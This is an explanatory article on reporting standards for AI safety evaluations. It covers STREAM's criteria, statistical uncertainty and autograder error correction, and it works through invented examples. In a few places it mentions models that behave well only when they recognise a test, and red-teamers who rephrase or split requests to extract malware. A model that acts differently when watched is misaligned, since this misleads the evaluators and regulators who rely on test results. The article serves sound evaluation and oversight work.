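# Reporting Standards for AI Safety Evaluations, and Whether a Report Shows How Good the Method Was

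## What a safety evaluation report is, and the two kinds of quality

Reporting standards for AI safety evaluations list what AI developers and outside testers should disclose about their safety tests. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or tends to behave harmfully, for example by lying to the person using it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these tests before they release a model and publish some of the results in a model report. Most readers cannot rerun the tests and have to rely on the report, so its quality matters a great deal, but they can easily mistake a good report for a good test.

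### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get it to perform. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when it could act in several ways, which researchers call its propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains both. For capability, the testers gave the model questions from a virology benchmark and compared its score with that of human experts. They ran only one behaviour test, which assessed honesty by looking for answers that contradict what the model learned in training.

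Capability and propensity results are poor guides to each other. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models access to dangerous tools and puts them under pressure to use them, and it found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. A weak model may use a dangerous tool as readily as a highly capable one, but to no effect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for both tests of capability, to find out which hazards exist, and tests of propensity, to judge how likely the harm is. It adds that the available tests cannot yet establish that a model lacks a particular harmful capability or behaviour.

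Behaviour tests will also pass a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A benchmark is a set of tasks that is the same for every model and is always scored the same way. One might consist of 100 questions about why a virology experiment went wrong. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare across models. However, a benchmark no longer separates models once most of them score near the top, and test conditions always differ somewhat from real use.

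In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker. A group of security specialists might spend two weeks trying to get a chatbot to write working malware by rephrasing the request, hiding it in a story or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Unlike a benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the outcome can depend heavily on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model has. They also warn that a team which finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, and the people writing them up rarely compare that text with what a motivated person could get from an ordinary web search.

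An uplift study makes that comparison. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 60 biology students into two groups and gives both the same laboratory planning task. Everyone may use the internet, but only one group may also use the AI model. If the group with the model averages 55 points and the other group averages 40, the uplift is 15 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that Anthropic ran a controlled trial on how much its model helped people with acquiring and planning bioweapons, and described it in the model report for Claude 4. *STREAM* adds that such a trial loses some of its value if outsiders cannot examine how the company ran it.

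### Four terms from the test room

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training (fine-tuning) and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation produces scores that understate what the model can do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits signatories to elicitation at least as strong as a realistic misuser could manage.

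A baseline is a comparison score, often from human experts on the same test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the model scored 23.8% on the virology benchmark and human experts scored 22%. Without the expert baseline, the model's score would look like a clear failure.

A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluator concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that uses a multiple-choice test, which is probably easier than the real laboratory work. The threshold is 60%, the score of novices with an undergraduate science background. A model that scores below 60% on this easier test very likely lacks the capability, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has it, so the evaluator needs to do more testing.

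An autograder is an AI model that marks another model's answers. Evaluators use one when the answers are open-ended and human experts would be slow and expensive. Autograders make mistakes and tend to favour answers from models of their own family, so a careful evaluator checks a sample of their marks against those of human graders.

### The model report

A model report, also called a system card, model card or safety card, is the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. The developer's own teams write most of it, usually in a hurry before a release. They sometimes draw on third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the model or review the tests. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also publish evaluation results.

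The name "model card" comes from a much shorter kind of document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about fairness, because commercial face-recognition systems had failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on other people, and nobody could have learned this from the documentation. The card would therefore break down a model's performance by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and name the uses for which the model was unsuitable. The two example cards covered a smile detector for photographs and a toxic-comment detector. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to disclose proprietary training techniques, and they left the amount of detail largely to the developer.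 Developers still use the name and still have that discretion, but they have added tests for bioweapons and hacking skills.

Those additions changed who reads the document and which decisions depend on it. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about model releases partly on evaluations. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. A developer may also postpone a release after a bad result. Releasing a model for anyone to download is often irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

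A company that has signed the EU code must give its model report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company submits an interim version. In the report, the company must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's performance, and how the scores compare with any human baselines. It must also justify going ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The public often gets much less. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that details of how companies reached their results could be scant.

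### Reporting quality and methodological quality

Reporting quality is how fully and clearly a report describes what the evaluators did. Methodological quality is how well they designed and ran the test. Medical researchers drew this distinction long before anyone tested AI models for danger, and they have clear examples of it. A well-run clinical trial has allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. *Inconsistency in the items included in tools used in general health research* distinguishes whether the concealment was appropriate (method) from whether the researchers reported how they did it (reporting). *A tutorial on methodological studies* (Mbuagbaw, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of good reporting of a weak method. If everyone in a trial knew who was getting which treatment and the report says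 so openly, the reporting is adequate, but the openness does not reduce the risk of bias.

The same split applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice with difficult virology. It writes 100 short-answer questions and sets a rule-out threshold of 60%, which is what novices score. There are four possible outcomes.

- Clear report, sound method. The developer tests a version of the model without safeguards, so that it does not refuse to answer, and tries several prompting strategies. The best of them yields 30 correct answers. The developer publishes all this, and adds that it fixed the threshold before the test. A reader can follow the reasoning to its conclusion, that the model lacks the capability, and can quarrel with any step.
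- Clear report, weak method. The developer tests the release version, which refuses 60 of the 100 questions, and marks every refusal as a wrong answer. The model gets 30 of the other 40 right. The developer publishes these figures, gives the score as 30% and concludes that the model lacks the capability. A reader with a pencil can see that the model answered 75% of the attempted questions correctly, well above the threshold, and can reject the conclusion.
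- Unclear report, sound method. The developer removes the safeguards, tries several prompting strategies and gets 30 correct answers. It then publishes a single sentence: the model scored 30% on an internal virology test, below the rule-out threshold.
- Unclear report, weak method. The developer marks 60 refusals as wrong answers, and publishes the same single sentence, word for word.

Someone who has only that sentence cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. *Cars, CONSORT 2010, and Clinical Practice*, a 2010 commentary on the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials, contains the same four-way table for medicine and puts every unclear report in a "grey zone of uncertainty". A well-run trial in that zone is no use to a doctor, who cannot tell that it was well run. A flawed trial with a clear report is better, because the doctor can at least see the flaw.

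Evaluators sometimes report flaws in their own tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although the voluntary standard it follows describes 20 as often necessary. It narrowed its assessment to fit the time. According to NPR, the agreed period had been five days. The disclosure did not lengthen the test, but readers now know to give a reassuring result less weight.

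### Why the two get mixed up

Readers can easily mistake the quality of a report for the quality of the test it describes. The main reason is that they usually have only the report, so they know only what the evaluators chose to include.

A completeness score, the share of a checklist's items that a report satisfies, is easy to mistake for a grade of the evaluation itself. Anyone with the checklist can calculate the score, whereas judging whether 100 virology questions really test the dangerous skill takes a virologist. In medicine, some researchers have used completeness scores to grade studies. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) object in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* that reporting checklists are meant to guide authors, and that adherence to a checklist is an inadequate stand-in for a study's quality. McCaslin and colleagues give much the same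 warning about their own standard for AI, noting that a developer can comply with it and still be describing "highly flawed" evaluations.

Developers often present dangerous-capability results in the format of a scientific paper but leave out basic details of the method. Readers used to scientific papers may give these reports the same trust.

The two qualities may be related. A team that is careful with its test may well be careful with its write-up, in which case a thorough report would be some evidence of a thorough method. The only way to learn how much evidence is to compare reports with what the researchers actually did, as medical researchers have done for clinical trials.

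Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a step the report doesn't mention was never done. A developer that never mentions checking its autograder against human experts may have skipped the check, or may have done it and left it out for lack of space. The statistician Douglas Altman, whom Logullo and colleagues quote, thought that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done", but readers of safety evaluations often have to.

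People who run a safety evaluation need to write it up so that an outsider can check it. When readers such as regulators, journalists or potential buyers of the model receive a report they cannot check, they still need to decide how much to believe it.

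## What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most detailed checklist for reporting a dangerous-capability test. Other groups have issued overlapping standards. Some list what a report should contain and others explain how to run the test, so a developer's claim to "follow a standard" means little unless the reader knows which one.

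### How STREAM scores a report

Version 1 of STREAM has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, such as whether the report gives the number of test questions. Each criterion has a "minimum" requirement and a "full credit" requirement, which adds details that an outsider would need to check the work. A report scores 1 on a criterion if it meets the minimum and includes all or most of the full-credit details, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise.

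STREAM's criterion on statistical uncertainty requires at least a measure such as a confidence interval, a range around the score that allows for chance variation. For full credit, the report must also state how many times the testers ran the benchmark. A developer that publishes an average of 47% over ten runs, with no measure of uncertainty, scores 0, because full-credit details don't count until the minimum is met.

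No benchmark has to meet all 28 criteria. Six apply only to tests with open-ended answers, three of them for human markers and three for autograders. Of the five on baselines, three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 20 criteria, and an open-ended test with a human baseline and an autograder has to meet 23. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise the evaluations only if it earns full marks throughout. They kept the half mark to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

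Only information in the model report itself counts toward its score. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper, and a developer uses the benchmark but leaves those scores out of its model report, the report fails the human-baseline criteria, even if it links to the paper. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss anything important. As a result, a 0 may mean only that the information is in a linked document.

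### What each group of criteria lets a reader work out

STREAM sorts its criteria into six groups. The three criteria on threat relevance connect the test to a danger. The report must describe a threat model: who might misuse the AI model, by what route, and which of its abilities would help them. In the example by McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with no more than a science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a highly dangerous pathogen. Such people usually lack laboratory technique, so PhD-level troubleshooting advice from a chatbot would be worrying. The report must also state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges and state whether the testers set them before or after the test. The report must also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed if necessary.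 For full credit, it must say whether the question is typical, because an unusually hard one would make the whole test look hard.

Nine criteria cover how the testers built and marked the test, which readers need to know to judge whether the score is reliable. The report must give the number of questions, the answer format and the origin of the answer key. If the testers altered someone else's benchmark, the report must explain the changes to get full credit. For example, in its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used an open-ended version of a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them without documentation.

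The other six of the nine apply to open-ended answers. If people marked the answers, the report must give their qualifications, describe their instructions and state whether they knew if a person or a model had written each answer. It must also state whether they agreed with one another. Full credit requires a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If an autograder marked the answers, the report must name the underlying model, describe how it awarded marks and state whether anyone checked it against human experts or another autograder.

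The three elicitation criteria cover whether the testers tried hard enough, and on the right version of the model. The report must identify the versions tested, state whether any matched the released one, and list the active safeguards. Full credit also requires an account of how hard the testers tried to get round the safeguards and, where it matters, how far refusals affected the result. This would reveal that the developer in the earlier example marked 60 refusals as wrong answers. The report must then list the elicitation methods, including prompts, tools and the number of attempts. Full credit requires detail, such as how the testers designed the prompts and what limits they set on computing time, because a bare mention of "custom fine-tuning" tells a reader very little.

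McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models with and without safeguards, because the results can be surprising. They cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards outperformed the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. They say the training that removes a model's refusals may also damage its abilities.

Three criteria cover the scores: summary statistics, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful statistics in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, but a single dangerous answer may matter more. Test conditions matter just as much. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up, but 63.7% with extra software support, more computing time and the best of five attempts. If the rule-out threshold were 60%, a report that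 gave only the lower figure would clear the model even though it exceeds the threshold under the other conditions.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guide for all kinds of evaluators, uses an example to show why the uncertainty criterion is needed. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%. If another model answers 87 correctly, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

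The baseline criteria let a reader judge whether a score is high or low. If the testers compared the model with people, the report must give the number of people, their qualifications and scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the testers motivated them, because bored or rushed experts will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If there was no human comparison, the report must explain why and offer some other reference point. For example, a developer with a weaker model can compare it with a stronger one from another company. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons of this kind can make each new model look acceptable next to the last while the models' abilities keep rising.

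Finally, five criteria on interpretation let a reader follow the developer from the scores to the decision. A developer can meet them once for all its chemical and biological tests. The report must state:

- what the developer concluded about the model's abilities and risk, and what it did as a result
- what evidence would have changed that conclusion (and, for full credit, whether the developer had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside party)
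- how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and, if anyone will be able to download it, over 12 to 24 months as well
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements about the results

These requirements are probably the hardest to satisfy once the evaluation has been run. A developer that first reads STREAM when writing its report can still look up the number of questions, but it can't register a prediction about results it has already seen.

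### How McCaslin and colleagues made it

STREAM grew out of a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, wrote in 2024 for analysing tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three lead authors each developed it separately, drawing on shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. To see whether different people would reach the same scores, they had five people apply a near-final version to two recent model reports, and then clarified the wording. They give no figure for how closely the five agreed, so it is hard to know how much a half-point difference between two reports means.

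They set four goals before drafting. The first was to prevent superficial compliance, so they replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' experience in the field. The second was to avoid unnecessary work for safety teams. When they wrote model answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they added a three-page template to save more time. The third was to avoid forcing developers to publish anything hazardous or proprietary, so a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if an independent party sees them and provides an attestation. The fourth was to leave little room for subjective judgement.

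These goals conflict. Specific questions are harder to evade and easier to score, but they make a report longer. To meet the minimum for the forecasting criterion, a developer needs only "some statement" about how performance might improve, which takes almost no effort to write and isn't very informative.

### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM measures reporting quality, and several of its criteria give full marks to a report that says the testers did not do something. A report can earn 1 point for stating that nobody checked the autograder and briefly explaining why, or for explaining why the testers tried only one set of conditions. These admissions are useful to readers, but they describe weaker tests, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

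Version 1 was still the current version in October 2025, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent model reports with the standard. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard could be extended relatively easily to cyberattacks or to AI systems that improve themselves, since many of the criteria would carry over. Extending it to red-teaming and uplift studies would be harder, because these depend on people as well as on the model. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. It recommends that evaluators disclose how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts on it. The task is often a compromise because, for safety, participants may have to build a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, and the substitute may not be equally hard to build.

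### Standards for running the test

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, produced AEF-1, which concerns the relationship between an outside tester and the company whose model it tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates version 1 to December 2025. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce announced the forum's launch, promised a new standard for independent evaluations, and listed speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organisations that test AI models.

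SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets the standard's five headings. For sufficient access, it asks for a version of the model without safety filters and discloses which versions it received. For conflicts of interest, it turns down funding that depends on the results and discloses the funding it accepts. For analytic autonomy, it chooses its own methods and controls its public write-up. For transparency, it lists its tests, tools, settings and results. For sensitive information, it lets developers see its report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

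Only some of this ends up in a report, because most of it is terms that the tester has to secure before starting work. Readers learn from the report whether the tester got them, as when SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 in some respects. It keeps a set of tasks that it never shares, and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest to detect models that were previously exposed to the test.

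*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the technical side of evaluation. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of nine countries and the European Union. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking, and it covers the steps in order: deciding what to measure, choosing a benchmark that measures it, designing the procedure, running it and looking for bugs.

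Its most concrete advice is about elicitation. Testers who adjust their prompts to raise the score should do so on different questions from those that produce the final score. The network describes reusing the same questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions matters more.

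Following this advice can make the score less precise when the benchmark is small. If a model answers 32 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 42%. If the testers hold back 25 questions for the final test and the model answers eight of them correctly, the score is still 32%, but the interval widens to about 17% to 52%.

According to the network's document, evaluators should record each change to the prompts, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the autograder's marking, along with the model version, the settings, the code version and the provider, since the same model may have different capabilities when served by different providers. They should publish some items with the results, including the reasoning effort, which is how much the model "thinks" before it answers, and any remarks by the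 model that it seems to be in a test. But the document mainly covers what evaluators should do and record. It has no checklist of what to publish and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

The network's July document builds on AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide aims to encourage voluntary practices that make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST invited comments on an initial public draft until 31 March 2026, and the July document still links to that draft. The network took its main design principles from the guide. Under these principles, testers should make results comparable between models, keep test conditions close to real use, and balance thoroughness against cost. NIST has since published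 another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments.

### Other formats for the report

The Canadian guidance, one of a series of posts by members of the same international network, is the broadest of the reporting standards. It applies to developers, outside testers, government agencies and academics. It asks evaluators to disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. Much of the post is about what to withhold, although the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as a case for maximum transparency. It recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test questions to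 keep developers from training their models on them. It also recommends adjusting the amount of detail to the audience: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, or the developer.

*Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist for reporting the circumstances of a test. It covers who the auditors were, their expertise, and their relationships with the organisation under evaluation. It also covers their access to the model, such as black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs, or white-box access, which also lets them examine the model's internal workings. Another item is whether the developer explicitly put any parts of the system off limits, which a reader would rarely learn from the scores. The checklist is meant to be flexible, and not every item will be relevant to every test.

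*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on the problems of evaluation reporting and proposed a short summary sheet for general-purpose models. The sheet lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, scoring method, score and style of prompting, and it has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a way to challenge the results, with a named team and a timetable for responding. They thought that most existing formats did not suit someone choosing a model, who needs its results across many benchmarks. A datasheet, for example, describes a dataset, and a benchmark card describes a benchmark. Model cards describe the model, but their original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure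 for safety tests.

A sheet like this makes gaps easy to see. The one Dhar and colleagues filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from China, lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but the entries for safety tests and outside risk assessments are all "N.A."

| Standard | What it covers | Who it is for | Report or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM v1, from McCaslin and colleagues | Each chemical or biological benchmark in a model report, and the conclusions the developer drew | Developers, and outsiders who score their reports | Report |
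| AEF-1, which SecureBio follows | Access, funding, independence, disclosure | Third-party evaluators | Mostly conduct |
| *Best Practice*, from the International Network | Choosing, running and debugging existing automated tests | Third-party evaluators | Mostly conduct |
| AI 800-2 draft, from NIST | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Evaluators generally | Mostly conduct |
| Guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Purpose, method, model, limits, conflicts of interest, what to withhold | All evaluators | Report |
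| *Audit Cards* | The auditors, their access and resources, conflicts of interest | Auditors and their readers | Report |
| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | A model's results across many benchmarks | Developers, and people choosing a model | Report |

### Where they disagree

The reporting standards differ most clearly on where information should appear. McCaslin and colleagues want everything in one document and give no credit for links. Dhar and colleagues want a short sheet that links to longer documents for more detail. Putting a human baseline in a linked paper is acceptable under Dhar and colleagues' approach but fails several of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria. The difference probably comes from their intended readers. Someone choosing a model wants to compare many results quickly, whereas a biosecurity expert reading a model report wants to examine one result in detail.

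There is also disagreement about how rigid a reporting standard should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recognises that common formats make reports easier to compare, but warns that overly rigid ones may encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about gaming, but respond by making the questions more specific. Both have a point, because a developer can answer a vague question with a vague sentence, or complete a fixed list while leaving out a serious problem that isn't on it.

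One such problem is tuning on the final test questions. None of STREAM's 28 criteria directly covers whether the testers kept separate questions for tuning, even though the International Network treats this as a basic precaution. In the model answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for elicitation, the testers try out their prompts on a representative subset of the questions, but the answer doesn't mention whether those questions also counted towards the final score. Tuning on the final questions tends to raise the score, so if a model still falls below a rule-out threshold, this error doesn't undermine the developer's conclusion. But it would be a serious flaw in a comparison between two models.

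AEF-1, *Audit Cards* and the Canadian guidance all cover conflicts of interest. STREAM covers the affiliations of the people who wrote and marked the test, but it also has a gap here, with no criterion on the evaluator's own financial ties. The conflict is obvious when a developer tests its own model but not when an outside tester does, and a report could meet every STREAM criterion without disclosing who paid for the work.

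### Choosing among them

STREAM is the natural choice for a developer with a chemical or biological benchmark, and its template is the quickest way to start using it. STREAM is also a reasonable starting point for a cybersecurity benchmark, but the developer will need to rewrite the threat model and, if the AI works as an agent in the test, add detail about its tools and environment.

An outside tester needs different standards at different stages. AEF-1 is most useful while the tester is still negotiating with the developer, because nobody can secure access or editorial control after the work is over. The International Network's document is for planning and running the test. When writing the report, the tester can use STREAM to report each benchmark and *Audit Cards* to report access and funding. If the results will go into the developer's model report, McCaslin and colleagues suggest splitting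 the reporting, with the tester covering the parts it knows best, such as how it built the test.

STREAM states that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. Its appendix refers readers to guidelines from medicine, including CONSORT for reporting a trial's results and SPIRIT for documenting its plan. The International Network recommends RAND's guidance on designing uplift studies.

The standards cover behaviour tests least well. STREAM's criteria are about dangerous capabilities, and the International Network's document explicitly leaves out tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave. An evaluator reporting how often a model lies to its users can start from the five Canadian disclosures, which are general enough to fit. STREAM's criteria on marking, model versions and uncertainty would also apply with little change. The evaluator should also report whether the model showed any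 sign of recognising the test.

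## Writing up one evaluation: a worked example

Omitting one detail from a report can change what a reader should conclude, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice rescue a failed virology experiment. It writes 48 questions, each describing a protocol and what went wrong. The model must name the step at fault, so a short script can mark the answers. The rule-out threshold is 60%, the average score of a group of novices. With its safeguards removed, the model gets 26 questions right, or 54%. The developer then sends 300 dangerous requests to the version it plans to release, with safeguards on, and an autograder flags 20% of the answers as harmful.

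The developer, the model and all their figures are invented. Figures from real studies come with the study's name.

### 26 right out of 48

A score of 54% on 48 questions is weak evidence that the model's true accuracy is below the 60% threshold, because a model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% would get 26 or fewer right about one time in four. With 5,000 questions, the same score would be enough to conclude that the model fell short. A reader who sees only "54%, below the 60% threshold" will draw that conclusion even though the test was too small to support it.

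A confidence interval makes this visible. The Wilson interval suits small tests. If p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), then:

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 26 out of 48, the centre is (0.542 + 0.040) / 1.080 = 0.539, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0748 / 1.080 = 0.136. The interval runs from about 40% to 67%, so the true accuracy could easily be above the 60% threshold. The whole interval would lie below 60% if the model got 22 or fewer of the 48 right, or if it scored the same 54% on a test of about 270 questions.

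Reports that give an interval usually use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it gives 40% to 68%, which is almost the same, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the model got none of the 48 right, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson gives 0% to 7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the simple formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian equivalent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the data, for tests of under 100 items. Even a crude interval would improve on common practice, since Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in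 which only 16% reported any statistics.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the developer wrote four questions about each of 12 experiments, a model may get all four right or all four wrong, depending on whether it understands the experiment. If this almost always happened, the test would give little more information than 12 questions, and the interval would widen to roughly 29% to 78%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. A report therefore needs to give the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

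### Ten runs of the same test

Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Suppose the developer runs its test ten times and gets between 22 and 30 right, with an average of 26. The repeated runs show that 26 was not a fluke. An interval calculated from the spread between runs alone is about 50% to 58%, entirely below the threshold.

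That interval describes only how well the model does on these 48 questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. A rule-out threshold concerns generalized accuracy, because a novice with a failed experiment will ask questions that are not among the 48.

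Miller shows how the two sources of uncertainty combine. If n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + run-to-run variance / K) / n

More runs shrink only the run-to-run part of the variance. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. With those values, the interval for the 48 questions would be about 45% to 63% after ten runs, and still about 46% to 62% after an unlimited number. The developer can't bring the upper end below 60% by rerunning the test, and needs more questions.

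A common mistake, treating the developer's ten runs as 480 separate answers, hides this. With 260 of those answers right, the Wilson interval is 50% to 59%. That seems to rule out the capability, but only because the calculation counts each question ten times. Miller warns against pooling answers this way. A report that gives an interval without saying how the developer calculated it can therefore be as misleading as one that gives no interval.

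Even McCaslin and colleagues' example of good uncertainty reporting may have this problem. It gives an invented average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Over ten runs, that standard deviation produces a margin of about 5 points either side of the average, which almost exactly matches the interval, so the interval probably covers only the variation between runs. STREAM lets the evaluator choose the measure of uncertainty, so a report can get full marks with an interval that is too narrow for the conclusion it supports.

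### What the autograder gets wrong

The second result, that 20% of the released version's answers were harmful, depends on an autograder that misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. To measure how often it makes each mistake, the developer asks two virologists to mark 200 answers, and they judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The autograder flags 90 of the harmful answers and passes 85 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) is 90% and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it passes) is 85%.

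Now suppose that 20 of the 300 answers to the dangerous requests are truly harmful. The autograder will flag 18 of them. It will also flag 15% of the 280 harmless answers, which is 42. That makes 60 flags out of 300, or 20%, which is what the developer observed. The true rate is therefore about 7%, and most of the flags are false alarms. The general formula is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

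Here the formula gives (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate from an imperfect grader overstates the true rate when it is low and understates it when it is high. The invented grader switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of 60%. If 80% of the answers were harmful, it would flag only 75%.

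An interval around the uncorrected rate doesn't help, because for 60 flags out of 300 it runs from 16% to 25%, which excludes the corrected rate of 7%. Lee and colleagues give an interval that also allows for the uncertainty in the two error rates, and here it runs from 0% to about 16%. The developer can say little more than that the released version probably gives harmful answers less than a sixth of the time.

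Many reports give only a measure of overall agreement between the autograder and human markers, such as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0.75 in the invented check, but it would also be 0.75 for a grader with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the corrected rate would then be 13%, twice as high. A developer can satisfy STREAM by reporting kappa alone, but readers can't make the correction from it.

The invented grader is realistic in this respect. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of ways to make audio models refuse harmful requests, checked its grader against human labels on 500 answers. The grader caught 183 of 186 harmful answers but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86%. Its kappa was 0.81. A grader with these error rates would flag about 18% of a model's answers even if only 5% were harmful. Arawjo's simulations also found that, for many agreement measures, statistical tests on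 raw autograder scores gave the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect".

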